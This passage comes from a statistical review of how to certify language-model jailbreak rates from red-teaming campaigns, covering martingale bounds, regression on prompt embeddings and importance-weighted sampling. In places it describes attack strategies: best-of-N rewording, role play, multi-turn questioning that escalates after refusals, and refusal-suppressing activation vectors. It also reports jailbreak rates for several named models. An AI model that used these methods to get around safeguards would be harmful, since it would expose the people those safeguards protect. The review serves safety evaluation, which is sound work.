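If the assumption holds, red-teamers may pick prompts however they like, because $f^*$ stays the same whatever they pick. The scores rule out some values of $f^*$ and leave a confidence region $\mathcal{C}_n$, which contains the true one with 95% confidence. For every prompt at once, tried or untried, we then have

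$$p(x)\le \max_{f\in\mathcal{C}_n}\mu(\langle f,x\rangle),\qquad\text{and so}\qquad R_D\le \max_{f\in\mathcal{C}_n}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\mu(\langle f,x\rangle)].$$

An analyst may choose $D$ after the campaign without sending its prompts to the model, since their vectors are enough. The highest limit over all allowed prompts is also an upper bound on the worst-case rate, which no average over attempts can provide.

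### Noise with a direction

To construct such a region, we need to know how far chance can pull the estimate of $f^*$ from the truth. Each attempt contributes its martingale difference, the score minus $p_t$, in the direction of its prompt. The total is a vector,

$$M_n=\sum_{t=1}^{n}(Y_t-p_t)\,x_t .$$

Akhavan and colleagues compare two ways of measuring the variation that this vector has accumulated:

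$$Q_n=\sum_{t=1}^{n}p_t(1-p_t)\,x_tx_t^{\top},\qquad V_n=\sum_{t=1}^{n}x_tx_t^{\top}.$$

$V_n$, the worst-case variation, measures how much the campaign has explored each direction, as if every attempt had the largest variance the noise bounds allow. $Q_n$, the predictable variation, weights each attempt by its actual variance. If every attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, $Q_n$ is 10,000 times smaller than $V_n$.

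Akhavan and colleagues bound the length of $M_n$ after dividing its component in each direction by the square root of that direction's predictable variation plus a constant $\rho\ge1$. With a single coordinate, this is $|M_n|/\sqrt{Q_n+\rho}$. The analyst fixes the constant in advance, and it prevents division by a number close to zero in directions that the campaign has hardly explored. Something like this constant seems unavoidable, because Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* that in more than one dimension no useful bound can be independent of the scale of the vectors without further assumptions about how the vectors arise.

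The size of the bound depends on the information gain,

$$\gamma_n=\tfrac12\log\det\left(I+\rho^{-1}V_n\right),$$

which grows with the number of directions that the campaign has explored in earnest. Take 1,000 attempts with vectors of length 1, and $\rho=100$. If all the prompts have the same vector, $\gamma_n$ is 1.2. If they divide equally among ten perpendicular directions, it is 3.5, and if every prompt has a direction of its own, it is 5.0. The number of coordinates in the embedding doesn't appear. That is why Akhavan and colleagues call their inequality dimension-free, and it applies even to vectors with infinitely many coordinates.

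Their Theorem 2.1 states that, with probability at least $1-2e^{-y}$, for every $n$,

$$\left\|(Q_n+\rho I)^{-1/2}M_n\right\|\le \sqrt\rho+\frac{4y+78\gamma_n}{\sqrt\rho}+\sqrt{6\,(y+3\gamma_n)}.$$

The proof keeps a running list of large directions. It adds a direction when the part of the prompts not yet covered by the list has built up variation of at least $\rho$ in that direction. It splits each new prompt vector into a part that lies within the listed directions and a remainder. The list depends only on prompts already chosen, so both parts remain martingales. The list never has more than $6\gamma_n$ directions, and the proof applies an older Bernstein-type inequality for finitely many dimensions to the part within them. It applies a Hoeffding-type inequality to the remainder. This second inequality ignores the actual variance, but that weakens the bound only slightly, because the variation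 in the small directions stays below $2\rho$ and the added $\rho$ already dominates the denominator. Each inequality fails with probability at most $e^{-y}$, which explains the factor of 2 in the theorem. The 78 comes from adding up the losses from each step, and Akhavan and colleagues note that more cumbersome proofs would give much smaller constants.

### Other inequalities of the same kind

Most work on adaptive regression uses a Hoeffding-type inequality that Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári published in 2011. They developed it for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees only that option's reward. In the notation above, it bounds $M_n$ relative to $V_n+\rho I$ by $\sqrt{2(\gamma_n+y)}$, with probability at least $1-e^{-y}$. The bound is dimension-free and has small constants, but like others of this type, it does not use the actual variance.

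Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, explain why this is a problem when successes are rare. Converting a bound relative to $V_n$ into one relative to $Q_n$ multiplies it by one over the square root of the smallest variance, a factor of 100 if some prompt succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. Their example is advertising, where perhaps one view in a thousand leads to a click. They proved the Bernstein-type inequality that Akhavan and colleagues apply to the large directions. It avoids this factor but contains a term proportional to the number of coordinates, $d$.

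Ziemann (2024), in *A Vector Bernstein Inequality for Self-Normalized Martingales*, gets constants close to the ideal ones for large samples, but under two conditions that fit red-teaming poorly. The inequality uses the largest variance of any attempt, so if one prompt works half the time, its variance is applied to all the others. It also requires the campaign, or the added constant, to supply enough variation in every direction, and this requirement grows with $d$.

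Several groups removed the explicit dependence on dimension in 2025. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (Bae and Lee, 2025) did so in May, two months before Akhavan and colleagues, by applying Freedman's inequality to a single number that tracks the growth of the vector's length. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (Metelli, Drago and Mussi, 2025) also starts from Freedman's inequality, and its bound replaces $V_n$ with $Q_n$ inside the information gain. Akhavan and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is sharper than their own.

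Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *A variational approach to dimension-free self-normalized concentration*, cover a much wider class of noise, including some with very heavy tails. But their main bound gives no guarantee until the prompts have covered every direction, which takes at least 768 attempts if the embedding has 768 coordinates. For one application, they show how to remove this limitation by moving part of the added constant into the measure of variation. They suspect their bound is still looser than it needs to be, and leave open whether one inequality can combine the advantages of all these results.

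### A thousand failures again

Giving every prompt the same one-coordinate vector, $x_t=1$, lets us compare these inequalities with the simple bound for a clean record and see how much their generality loosens the bound. $M_n$ is then the sum of each score minus its $p_t$, and without any assumption about regression, the noise inequalities bound the average rate over the attempts made.

After 1,000 failures, $M_n$ equals $-1{,}000\,\bar p_n$, and $Q_n$ is at most $1{,}000\,\bar p_n(1-\bar p_n)$. For 95% confidence, Theorem 2.1 needs $y=\ln 40\approx3.69$. With $\rho=105$, which is close to the best choice for this number of attempts, the information gain is 1.18 and the right-hand side of the theorem is $10.2+10.4+6.6=27.2$. So

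$$\frac{1{,}000\,\bar p_n}{\sqrt{1{,}000\,\bar p_n(1-\bar p_n)+105}}\le 27.2,$$

which holds up to $\bar p_n\approx 51\%$. A thousand refusals in a row would only certify that the average success rate was below about one half. Akhavan and colleagues also give a version that chooses $\rho$ from the data, but with a leading constant of 100 it excludes nothing at all here.

The table gives the corresponding limits for the other inequalities, each with its constants chosen in advance to suit 1,000 attempts.

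| Inequality | Upper limit, 0 of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Direct argument for a clean record | 0.30% |
| Faury and colleagues, $d=1$ | 2.5% |
| Akhavan and colleagues, version for a few directions (Theorem 2.3) | 3.3% |
| Chugg and Ramdas, vector bound | 4.4% |
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, as Akhavan and colleagues state it (Theorem 2.4) | 9.6% |
| Akhavan and colleagues, main result (Theorem 2.1) | 51% |
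| Bae and Lee | 60% |
| Metelli and colleagues | 61% |

Using the fact that a score minus its mean has a range of 1, not 2, would reduce the 9.6% to 4.8%. Even then, every vector inequality does at least eight times worse than the direct argument. The three weakest were designed for many dimensions and changing variances, with more emphasis on correct growth rates than on small constants. A better proof may well make them competitive. Until then, an analyst whose campaign stayed within a few directions should prefer Theorem 2.3, because its bound depends on the number of directions explored so far rather than the number of coordinates in the embedding.

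### The price of rare jailbreaks

The noise inequality is only half of the method. To get a region for $f^*$, Akhavan and colleagues fit a logistic regression $\hat f_n$ to the scores, with a penalty on long vectors, and assume a known limit $b$ on the length of $f^*$. Write $\beta_n$ for any valid bound on the noise, such as the right-hand side of Theorem 2.1, and $\hat A_n$ for the predictable variation that the fitted regression implies. Their Theorem 3.1 states that, as long as the noise bound holds,

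$$\left\|(\hat A_n+\rho I)^{1/2}(f^*-\hat f_n)\right\|\le \omega_n=u_n(6+2u_n^3)\sqrt{\rho},\qquad u_n=\frac{\beta_n}{\sqrt\rho}+b .$$

The noise bound limits how steep the regression's loss function can be at the true $f^*$. To turn that limit into a bound on the distance between $f^*$ and $\hat f_n$, we also need to know how sharply the loss curves between them. The loss is nearly flat wherever successes are very rare, and the powers of $u_n$ account for that flatness.

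Prompts that rarely succeed make $\omega_n$ large. Since prompt vectors have length at most 1, a prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success requires $b$ to be at least 9.2. Then $u_n$ is also at least 9.2, and $\omega_n$ exceeds $14{,}000\sqrt\rho$ even without noise. A tighter version of Theorem 2.1 could not reduce this.

Suppose a red-teamer sends this one prompt over and over, and we want to know its log-odds to within 1, or its odds to within a factor of 2.7. Each attempt adds about 0.0001 to the variation. The variation has to reach $\omega_n^2$, which is more than 200 million even with $\rho=1$, so the red-teamer would need about 2 trillion attempts.

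Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, do far better by going back to betting. Imagine a gambler who believes in some vector $f$ and bets against the true $f^*$. At fair odds, her wealth is the probability that $f$ gives to the observed scores divided by the probability that $f^*$ gives to them. This ratio is a nonnegative martingale, so Ville's inequality applies. Lee and colleagues spread the initial stake evenly over all allowed vectors. Since those near the best fit $\hat f_n$ explain the scores almost as well as it does, $\hat f_n$ can't explain them very much better than $f^*$ unless the gambler has become improbably rich. With 95% confidence, therefore, at every $n$,

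$$\mathcal{L}_n(f^*)-\mathcal{L}_n(\hat f_n)\le \ln 20+d\ln\frac{2e\,b\,L_n}{d},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_n(f)$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that $f$ gives to the scores, $\hat f_n$ is now the best fit of length at most $b$, and $L_n$ is the steepest slope of $\mathcal{L}_n$ over the allowed vectors. The formula applies when the fraction is at least $e$, as it is in the examples below.

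The length limit $b$ now appears only inside a logarithm. With $b=10$ and one coordinate, 1,000 failures give an upper limit of 1.4%. For the prompt that works once in 10,000 attempts, about 270,000 attempts are enough to bring the upper limit on the odds within a factor of 2.7 of the true odds. The simpler ellipsoid that Lee and colleagues derive from this region needs about 5 million. An attack program could reach these numbers, though the half-stake limit on the average rate needs only about 45,000 for the same precision.

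Akhavan and colleagues acknowledge that their dependence on $b$ is worse, but their method works in infinitely many dimensions and allows a judge to grade replies anywhere between 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues use logistic regression, which they restrict to scores of exactly 0 or 1.

### Directions that nobody has tried

Ruth's 1,000 attempts all failed, while Tom found a prompt that works four times in five. Suppose prompts have two coordinates, and all of Ruth's have the vector $(1,0)$ while Tom's has $(0,1)$. With $b=10$ again, the region of Lee and colleagues applied to Ruth's record gives an upper limit of 2.3% for prompts like hers. The limit was 1.4% with one coordinate, and the extra dimension accounts for the increase. For a prompt like Tom's, the limit is 99.99%, which is little more than a restatement of the assumption about $b$. For a prompt in between, with the vector $(0.8,0.6)$,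 it is 93%. This prompt resembles Ruth's more than Tom's, but her failures provide almost no information about it, because the second coordinate could still add a great deal to the log-odds.

Adding Tom's 1,000 attempts, 800 of them successful, lowers the limit for the intermediate prompt from 93% to 11%. His successes lower it because they show how much the second coordinate contributes. Regression is attractive mainly because it uses each record to estimate a different part of $f^*$ and combines them into one statement about the model, rather than averaging the two records.

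But real embeddings have far more than two coordinates. In the 768 dimensions of a common small embedding, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit of 96% for a single prompt that has failed 1,000 times. The prompt would have to fail about 840,000 times in a row to bring the limit down to 1%. The dimension-free inequalities have an advantage here because their limits for a repeated prompt are the same in 768 dimensions as in one.

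An upper limit on the worst-case rate is harder still to obtain, because the attempts must cover every direction in which an allowed prompt could lie. If every prompt tried succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts, the ellipsoid of Lee and colleagues requires more than 3 trillion attempts to fix the log-odds to within 1 in all 768 directions. Compressing the embedding to ten coordinates would make the number of attempts manageable, but the analyst would then have to assume that those ten coordinates determine the chance of a jailbreak.

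### Can a prompt's embedding predict its success?

This approach depends entirely on the assumption that some $f^*$ gives exactly the right probability for every prompt, a setting Lee and colleagues call "realizable". There is good evidence that embeddings contain information about attacks, but it falls well short of showing that such an $f^*$ exists.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) trains detectors on 768-coordinate embeddings from a small language model. An ordinary logistic regression on the average embedding scores 0.998 at telling attack prompts from benign ones. The paper's main detector, however, gives nearly the same distribution of scores to six families of attack, from direct requests to role play. It learned to recognise attempts, whether or not they would succeed. Near-perfect detection is therefore no evidence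 that a regression can predict success, although the result doesn't prove that embeddings lack information about which attacks succeed.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs* (2025) comes closer to the right question by defining a jailbreak probability for each input to a model that handles images as well as text. It trains a network to predict the measured probability from the target model's internal states, which should be more informative than an outside embedding because they reflect how the target processes the prompt. But the predictor is a nonlinear network trained for low average squared error, while a confidence region needs the error to be negligible for each prompt an attacker might choose.

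Simple text features seem to predict attack success poorly. *Guardians of the Agentic System* (2025) compared attack success rates across several models with three measures of how varied the jailbreak prompts were, and found no consistent relationship. This is weak evidence about embeddings, which capture meaning as well as wording, but it is a reason not to build $x$ from a few convenient statistics.

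Attacks that change only the surface of a prompt are a more direct problem. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends many altered versions of the same prompt until one works. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) models this attack by giving each altered version its own success probability. In a linear regression, these probabilities can't differ much between versions with nearby vectors. With $b=10$ and two versions at a distance of 0.1, the log-odds differ by at most 1. If one version succeeds 1% of the time, the regression implies that the other succeeds at most 2.7% of the time, so it is wrong if the second version actually succeeds 80% of the time.

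### Attackers who find the regression's mistakes

When the regression is wrong, adaptive choice of prompts becomes harmful again. Suppose many different prompts share the same vector. One in twenty of them works 80% of the time and the rest almost never work, so a distribution $D$ that draws from them evenly has a rate of about 4%. A tester who draws 1,000 prompts from $D$ will see about 40 successes, and a regression that assumes a single probability for all of them will give a sensible estimate of $R_D$, even though it is wrong about every individual prompt.

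Ruth, however, keeps to wordings that fail, and Tom repeats one that works. Lee and colleagues' region puts the success probability of every prompt with this vector below 1.4% when computed from Ruth's 1,000 failures, and above 72% when computed from Tom's 800 successes. Both bounds have a nominal confidence of 95%, but both are false for $R_D$. The martingale limits on Ruth's and Tom's average rates remain correct.

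The general reason is that the regression's errors add up differently from noise. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap between a prompt's true probability and the best logistic prediction. In the Hoeffding-type inequality, these gaps can add as much as $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ to the left-hand side, while the allowance for noise grows only logarithmically. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and one coordinate, the two are equal after about 90,000 attempts, after which the regression's error matters more than chance. If the tester draws prompts at random, positive and negative gaps tend to cancel, so the total is usually smaller. If an attacker repeats whatever works better than predicted, the positive gaps accumulate and the total can come close to the maximum.

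Supporters of regression can drop the linear assumption. Metelli and colleagues replace it with a kernel, a measure of similarity between prompts that amounts to using infinitely many features, and Bae and Lee replace it with a wide neural network. Either method can represent far more complicated patterns of success, but both need a limit, set in advance, on how complicated the true pattern is. For a kernel this limit is again $b$. If two prompts are 0.1 apart in the feature space, and one works once in 10,000 attempts while the other works 80% of the time, $b$ must be at least 106. In the region of Akhavan and colleagues, $\omega_n$ would then exceed 250 million times $\sqrt\rho$. A more flexible regression is less likely to be wrong but certifies less, and we cannot determine from the scores how large $b$ has to be for prompts that nobody has sent.

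Regression is much safer for choosing which prompt to try next. Bandit algorithms built on these regions choose the option with the highest upper limit, here the prompt that could still prove most dangerous. If the regression is wrong, the red-teamer wastes some attempts, but any jailbreak she finds is real, and the martingale bounds on her average rate still hold.

To certify a rate, we would first have to check the regression's predictions on prompts from $D$. The obvious check is to draw a fresh random sample from $D$, send those prompts to the model and compare the successes with the predictions. But that sample would give an estimate of $R_D$ without the regression.

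## The view that only known sampling probabilities give a rate

A random sample from $D$ bounds $R_D$ without a regression, but attempts that red-teamers choose do not. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) rules out arbitrary sampling as a test of average performance. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that an input that triggers a failure does not by itself show how often the failure occurs.

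But adaptive attacks can still use random sampling. A computer can draw every prompt at random from a distribution that shifts towards whatever has worked so far. If it records the probability of each draw, the attempts give a limit on $R_D$.

### Weighting each score by its odds

Let $h_t(x)$ be the probability that the computer draws prompt $x$ for attempt $t$, in a fresh conversation. This probability can depend on every earlier prompt, reply and score, as long as the computer settles it before the draw. The reweighted score is

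$$\phi_t=\frac{D(x_t)}{h_t(x_t)}\,Y_t .$$

The fraction is the prompt's weight. If the computer draws a prompt ten times as often as $D$ would, each success with it counts for a tenth. Given the history, the expected reweighted score is

$$\sum_x h_t(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{h_t(x)}\,p(x)=\sum_x D(x)\,p(x)=R_D .$$

The probabilities $h_t$ cancel as long as $h_t(x)$ is positive for every prompt that $D$ could produce. Statisticians call this method inverse-probability weighting, or importance sampling when they choose the probabilities to reduce the variance.

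Suppose $D$ contains two prompts. An outright request has probability 0.9 and works 1% of the time, and a role play has probability 0.1 and works 50% of the time, so $R_D=0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.5=0.059$. If the computer draws each with probability one half, the weights are 1.8 and 0.2, and the expected reweighted score is $0.5\times1.8\times0.01+0.5\times0.2\times0.5=0.059$. Suppose the role play succeeds and the computer raises the role play's probability to 0.9. The weights become 9 and 1/9, and the expected score is $0.1\times9\times0.01+0.9\times\frac19\times0.5$, which is again 0.059. Adapting the probabilities changes how much the scores vary but not their conditional mean.

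So $\phi_t-R_D$ is a martingale difference, and $R_D$ stays fixed while the attacker learns. An analyst can therefore keep the tightest bound on $R_D$ found so far, which she can't do for the average jailbreak rate of the attempts made.

*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) constructs confidence sequences from such scores. Off-policy inference estimates how well one rule for choosing actions would have done, using data that a different rule collected. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) had already derived intervals from bets on reweighted scores. Waudby-Smith and colleagues prove that the bets remain valid when the collecting rule learns from the whole history. They require every weight to be finite and the analyst to be able to compute it. This excludes bandit algorithms that always pick the option with the highest upper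 confidence limit, because their choices are not random. Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the current probability that it is the best one, is allowed.

Very small sampling probabilities, even when known, can make the estimated rate unreliable. If a prompt makes up 1% of $D$ but the computer draws it only once in a million attempts, its weight is 10,000. Ten thousand failures would probably not include it, although it could add one percentage point to $R_D$. Adaptive medical trials have the same problem, which *Semiparametric Efficient Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (Cook, Mishler and Ramdas, 2023) addresses by keeping every assignment probability above a minimum.

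### A tenth at random and the rest from an attacker

For red-teaming, the easiest floor is to keep drawing some prompts from $D$. Suppose an attack program has 10,000 attempts. Before each one, it draws from $D$ with probability 0.1 and otherwise from its own attack distribution $a_t$, which it updates after every score. Then

$$h_t(x)=0.1\,D(x)+0.9\,a_t(x),$$

and no weight can exceed 10.

The simplest analysis ignores the attacks and uses only the attempts that come from $D$, of which there are about 1,000. If they all fail, the clean-record bound puts $R_D$ below 0.30%, even if the other 9,000 attempts produced hundreds of jailbreaks.

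To use all 10,000 attempts, we can adapt the gambler's argument. Since $\phi_t/10$ lies between 0 and 1 and has mean $R_D/10$, multiplying her wealth by

$$\frac{1-\phi_t/10}{1-R_D/10}$$

at each attempt is a fair bet. If every attempt fails, we get

$$R_D<10\left(1-20^{-1/10{,}000}\right),$$

which is also 0.30%. The 9,000 failed attacks have not improved the limit at all. They could all have missed the same weakness, in which case only the random tenth would have had a chance of finding it.

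Suppose the program discovers Tom's prompt and, like him, gets 800 successes from 1,000 attempts. If $D$ produces this prompt once in a million draws and the program's attack distribution has settled on it entirely, its weight is about $0.000001/0.9$, or 0.0000011. The 800 jailbreaks make up 8% of the 10,000 attempts, but together they count as only 0.0009 of a success. They raise the average reweighted score by 0.000009 percentage points, and the upper limit stays at 0.30%. This is correct, because a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance under $D$ can add at most one in a million to $R_D$, even if it always works.

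Attacks help more when they find a weakness that appears reasonably often in prompts from $D$. Suppose 1% of the prompts in $D$ share a weakness and succeed half the time, while the rest always fail, so $R_D$ is 0.50%. The attack program learns to recognise the weak prompts and draws them in the same proportions as $D$ does. The table gives the limits for a typical run, with the stakes chosen in advance to suit such a run. Each lower and upper limit holds with 95% confidence on its own.

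| Plan for the 10,000 attempts | Upper limit if all fail | Limits when $R_D$ is 0.50% |
|---|---|---|
| All from $D$ | 0.03% | 0.35% to 0.69% |
| Half from $D$, half attacks, reweighted | 0.06% | 0.48% to 0.56% |
| A tenth from $D$, ignoring the attacks | 0.30% | 0.13% to 1.26% |
| A tenth from $D$, the rest attacks, reweighted | 0.30% | 0.49% to 0.80% |

When only a tenth of the prompts come from $D$, reweighting the attacks brings the lower limit close to the true rate, because the attacks measure the known weakness very precisely. The upper limit remains 0.30 percentage points above the true rate to allow for weaknesses that the attacker missed. Drawing all 10,000 prompts from $D$ would give a tighter upper limit than this plan, and in this example an even split between $D$ and the attacks gives a tighter one still.

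Waudby-Smith and colleagues also show how to get an upper limit on $R_D$ without knowing the largest possible weight. Their "mirroring trick" reweights failures instead of successes, which gives a lower limit on $1-R_D$. On its own, this gives a loose limit in the mixed design. If all 10,000 attempts fail, and 1,000 of them have weight 10 while the rest have weight close to zero, the limit on $R_D$ is about 7%, because the weights vary so much. But they also allow the analyst to subtract a prediction of each score and add back its average under $D$. Predicting that every attempt will fail brings the limit down to 0.33%. A bad prediction would widen the interval, but the interval would still be valid.

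In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried the mixed design on school mathematics problems. They made about 100,000 versions of each problem by varying the names and numbers, and took $D$ to be uniform over the versions. Their program repeatedly sampled problems, checked which ones the model got wrong, and shifted its distribution towards the values in those problems. On one template, 81% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved a single value, an area of 35. With a tenth of the final distribution reserved for uniform draws, the program needed 156 times fewer problems than uniform sampling for an interval of the same width.

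That was by far the largest gain. With the same tenth, no other combination of model and template gained more than a factor of about 17, and there was almost no gain where errors were spread out. On the template with the largest gain, the factor fell to 1.06 when the model answered by majority vote over 4 replies instead of 16, because more of the errors were then haphazard.

Kim and colleagues' intervals also rely on a normal approximation, which can fail if the attack distribution has missed a group of failures. They checked coverage over 100 repeated samples and reported only estimates whose coverage was within one percentage point of the intended 99%. A red-teamer can't make this check in a real campaign, since it requires knowing the true rate. She could use the betting interval instead, but its upper limit would be higher.

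### A fixed pool of prompts

*CELEUS* (2026) applies inverse-probability weighting to benchmarks, where the aim is to estimate a model's average score on a pool of $N$ items without judging them all. Before the evaluation starts, a smaller model supplies a guess $g_j$ for the score $Y_j$ of every item. At each step, the program draws an unjudged item $i$ with probability $h_t(i)$, obtains its score, and computes the signal

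$$\hat S_t=\frac1N\left(\sum_{j\ \text{judged}}Y_j+\sum_{j\ \text{unjudged}}g_j\right)+\frac{Y_i-g_i}{N\,h_t(i)} ,$$

where the sums describe the pool just before the draw. The bracket is the total score with guesses filling the gaps. On average over the draw, the last term equals the total error of the remaining guesses, divided by $N$. The signal's conditional mean is therefore the pool's true average, however poor the guesses are.

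The program is more likely to pick items whose guesses look unreliable, but when $m$ items are left, each has at least a $0.4/m$ chance of being picked, which is 40% of its chance under uniform sampling. A betting argument then gives a confidence sequence for the pool average.

To make a claim about the population the pool came from, the program adds a correction for the chance that the pool is unrepresentative. For scores between 0 and 1 and a pool of $N$ items, the correction is $\sqrt{\ln(2/\alpha_2)/(2N)}$ on each side, where $\alpha_2$ is its share of the error allowance. With $\alpha_2=0.025$, it is 0.57 percentage points for the smallest pool in the experiments (68,221 items) and would be 8.4 points for a pool of 313 requests, the size of the jailbreak benchmark StrongREJECT. Judging more items from the same pool doesn't reduce it. An analyst who defines $D$ as the pool itself doesn't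 need the correction, but the certificate then covers only the prompts in the pool.

On benchmarks of film-review sentiment, exam questions and news topics, CELEUS needed 54%, 60% and 62% fewer judged items than a betting method with uniform sampling and no guesses. Uniform sampling without replacement, combined with the same kind of signal but no guesses, saved 37% to 46%. The guesses and the choice of informative items account for the rest. CELEUS needs the target model's outputs on the whole pool before it can choose which items to judge, so it would suit red-teamers who rely on expensive human judges but would not reduce the number of queries to the model.

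Cer-Eval, an earlier method that groups similar items, is valid when the groups are fixed in advance, but its practical version redraws them as scores come in. In a simulation from the same experiments, designed to expose this problem, Cer-Eval's 95% intervals missed the true value 16% of the time when the program stopped, compared with 2% for CELEUS.

CELEUS certifies average performance, so it provides little protection against an attacker who can choose the worst item. A prompt that always produces a jailbreak adds only 0.0015 percentage points to the average over 68,221 items. The experiments also stopped once the interval was 5 percentage points wide, which is far too wide for a jailbreak rate near 1%.

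### Conversations as single draws

Attackers often need several turns, and each turn depends on the model's last reply. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) avoids reweighting by treating the whole conversation as one draw. Its framework, C3LLM, starts from a harmful goal, such as a cyberattack, and 100 milder questions related to it. It links questions whose meanings are similar but not nearly identical, and defines four distributions over conversations.

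One distribution picks questions at random and adds a jailbreak prompt to each with probability 0.2. A second follows the links from question to question, and a third does the same but always ends on a question close to the harmful goal. The fourth adapts to the model's responses, making questions closer to the goal more likely after an answer and milder ones more likely after a refusal.

For each goal and distribution, Wang and colleagues draw 50 conversations, ask GPT-4o whether any reply in each was catastrophic, and compute a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. The conversations are independent trials, even though the questions within an adaptive conversation are not, because each conversation starts afresh and follows the same random rule. Each therefore has the same probability of producing a catastrophic reply. The conversations would no longer be independent if the attacker learned from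 earlier ones, as most red-teamers do.

The certified quantity is therefore the chance that a new campaign succeeds when the attacker follows one simple rule. The table gives the median lower and upper limits over the 40 cybercrime goals for four of the six models.

| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Adapting to refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1% to 93.5% | 54.3% to 81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2% to 89.2% | 56.5% to 83.0% |
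| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8% to 20.5% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| Nova Premier | 0.0% to 7.1% | 0.0% to 7.1% |

Adapting to refusals was much more effective than asking random questions with jailbreaks against Claude Sonnet 4, but less effective against DeepSeek-R1. A ranking of attacks on one model may therefore not apply to another.

The medians describe a typical goal and are not confidence intervals for the 40 goals together. Each interval has a 5% chance of error, so one or two of the 40 in each cell could be wrong. The method is much better at showing that a model is risky than that it is safe. With 50 conversations, the upper limit can't fall below 7.1% even if none succeeds, which explains the figures for Nova Premier.

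### Rare replies to one prompt

Even for a single prompt, a harmful reply may be so rare that ordinary sampling never produces one. The Clopper–Pearson interval that Nazeri and colleagues apply to a fixed prompt then has a lower limit of zero, which is uninformative because every probability is at least zero.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that this matters in practice. They sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five fairly small models without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B's most predictable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful reply.

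To estimate such small probabilities with fewer replies, Angell and colleagues sample from an unsafe version of the model, made by adding a vector that discourages refusal to the model's internal activations. They weight each harmful reply by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. This is inverse-probability weighting applied to replies instead of prompts. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on a closed model.

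Angell and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased, but they don't provide a guaranteed interval. They mix the unsafe model with the original, as in the design with a tenth from $D$, but they do so at every token (a word or piece of a word). If the two models are mixed equally, the weight is at most 2 for one token, but it can reach $2^{20}$, about a million, for a 20-token reply.

If a coin toss before each reply decided which model wrote all of it, the weight could not exceed 2 and a betting interval would be possible. But with 500 replies, the interval's upper limit would be at least 1.2%, over a hundred times the probability being estimated. The guarantee has to allow for harmful replies that the unsafe model almost never writes, but the estimate works well only if there are few such replies.

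Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many replies in parallel without changing the model. They pause at intervals to sort the unfinished replies into groups by how likely they seem to turn harmful. They then copy replies in the groups that seem more likely to turn harmful and drop some from crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful replies, and it is unbiased however the unfinished replies are sorted.

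The gains in sample efficiency are modest. For a toxic continuation of a children's story, with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best way of sorting was 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling. Sorting by the toxicity score alone was less efficient than not sorting at all. The best method's estimate, averaged over 40 runs, was within 5% of the reference value, but the standard deviation between runs was larger than the probability being estimated.

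On StrongREJECT requests, with 1,024 replies per run, the method's estimates were closer to the reference value than those of two competing methods in the three categories reported for Llama 3.1 8B. For illegal goods, its average estimate was 0.31%, against a reference of 0.25%. These averages come from only five runs.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate becomes approximately normal as the number of parallel replies grows, but this doesn't guarantee a valid interval for any particular number of replies. One could treat each complete run as a single observation between 0 and 1 and use a martingale bound, but 40 runs could not give an upper limit below about 7%. Liu and colleagues' method does have an advantage if the judge's criteria change. When they broadened the definition of a toxic story after sampling, the two competing methods underestimated the new probability by about 60%,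 while most versions of their method stayed within about 2%.

### Attackers who keep no odds

This approach is difficult to apply to human red-teamers because nobody can say how likely a tester was to type a particular sentence. A guess is not good enough, because if the tester had a 40% chance of sending a prompt and the log records 80%, the prompt's successes count for half as much as they should.

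The simplest reply is to let her choose prompts freely and mix in random draws from $D$. The limit of 0.30% after 1,000 failed random draws requires no information about how she chose her other 9,000 prompts. She could also list candidates before each attempt and let a computer draw from the list with recorded probabilities, still mixing in prompts from $D$. The list becomes part of the history, so only the final draw has to be random. However, reweighting also requires the probability of each of her prompts under $D$. If $D$ is a fixed collection, any new prompt she invents has probability zero and doesn't count.

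Attack programs are easier to handle because many already choose prompts at random. If a program can't report the probability of each prompt, a tester can restart it many times and count successful campaigns, as Wang and colleagues do with conversations.

Critics can also object that real attackers do not draw from $D$. Ordinary users may not either. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite the StrongREJECT requests without trying to make them more effective, and the chance of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of replying harmfully to the original wording and a 19% chance with the most harmful of 25 rewrites. A distribution that contains only the benchmark's wording could badly understate the rate for people who ask the same thing in other words.

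Defenders of this view can answer by choosing $D$ more carefully, for instance by adding paraphrases or drawing from logs of real use. They can also reweight one set of attempts for several distributions, provided that every prompt in those distributions had some chance of being sampled. The analyst must then name the distributions in advance and split the error allowance among them.

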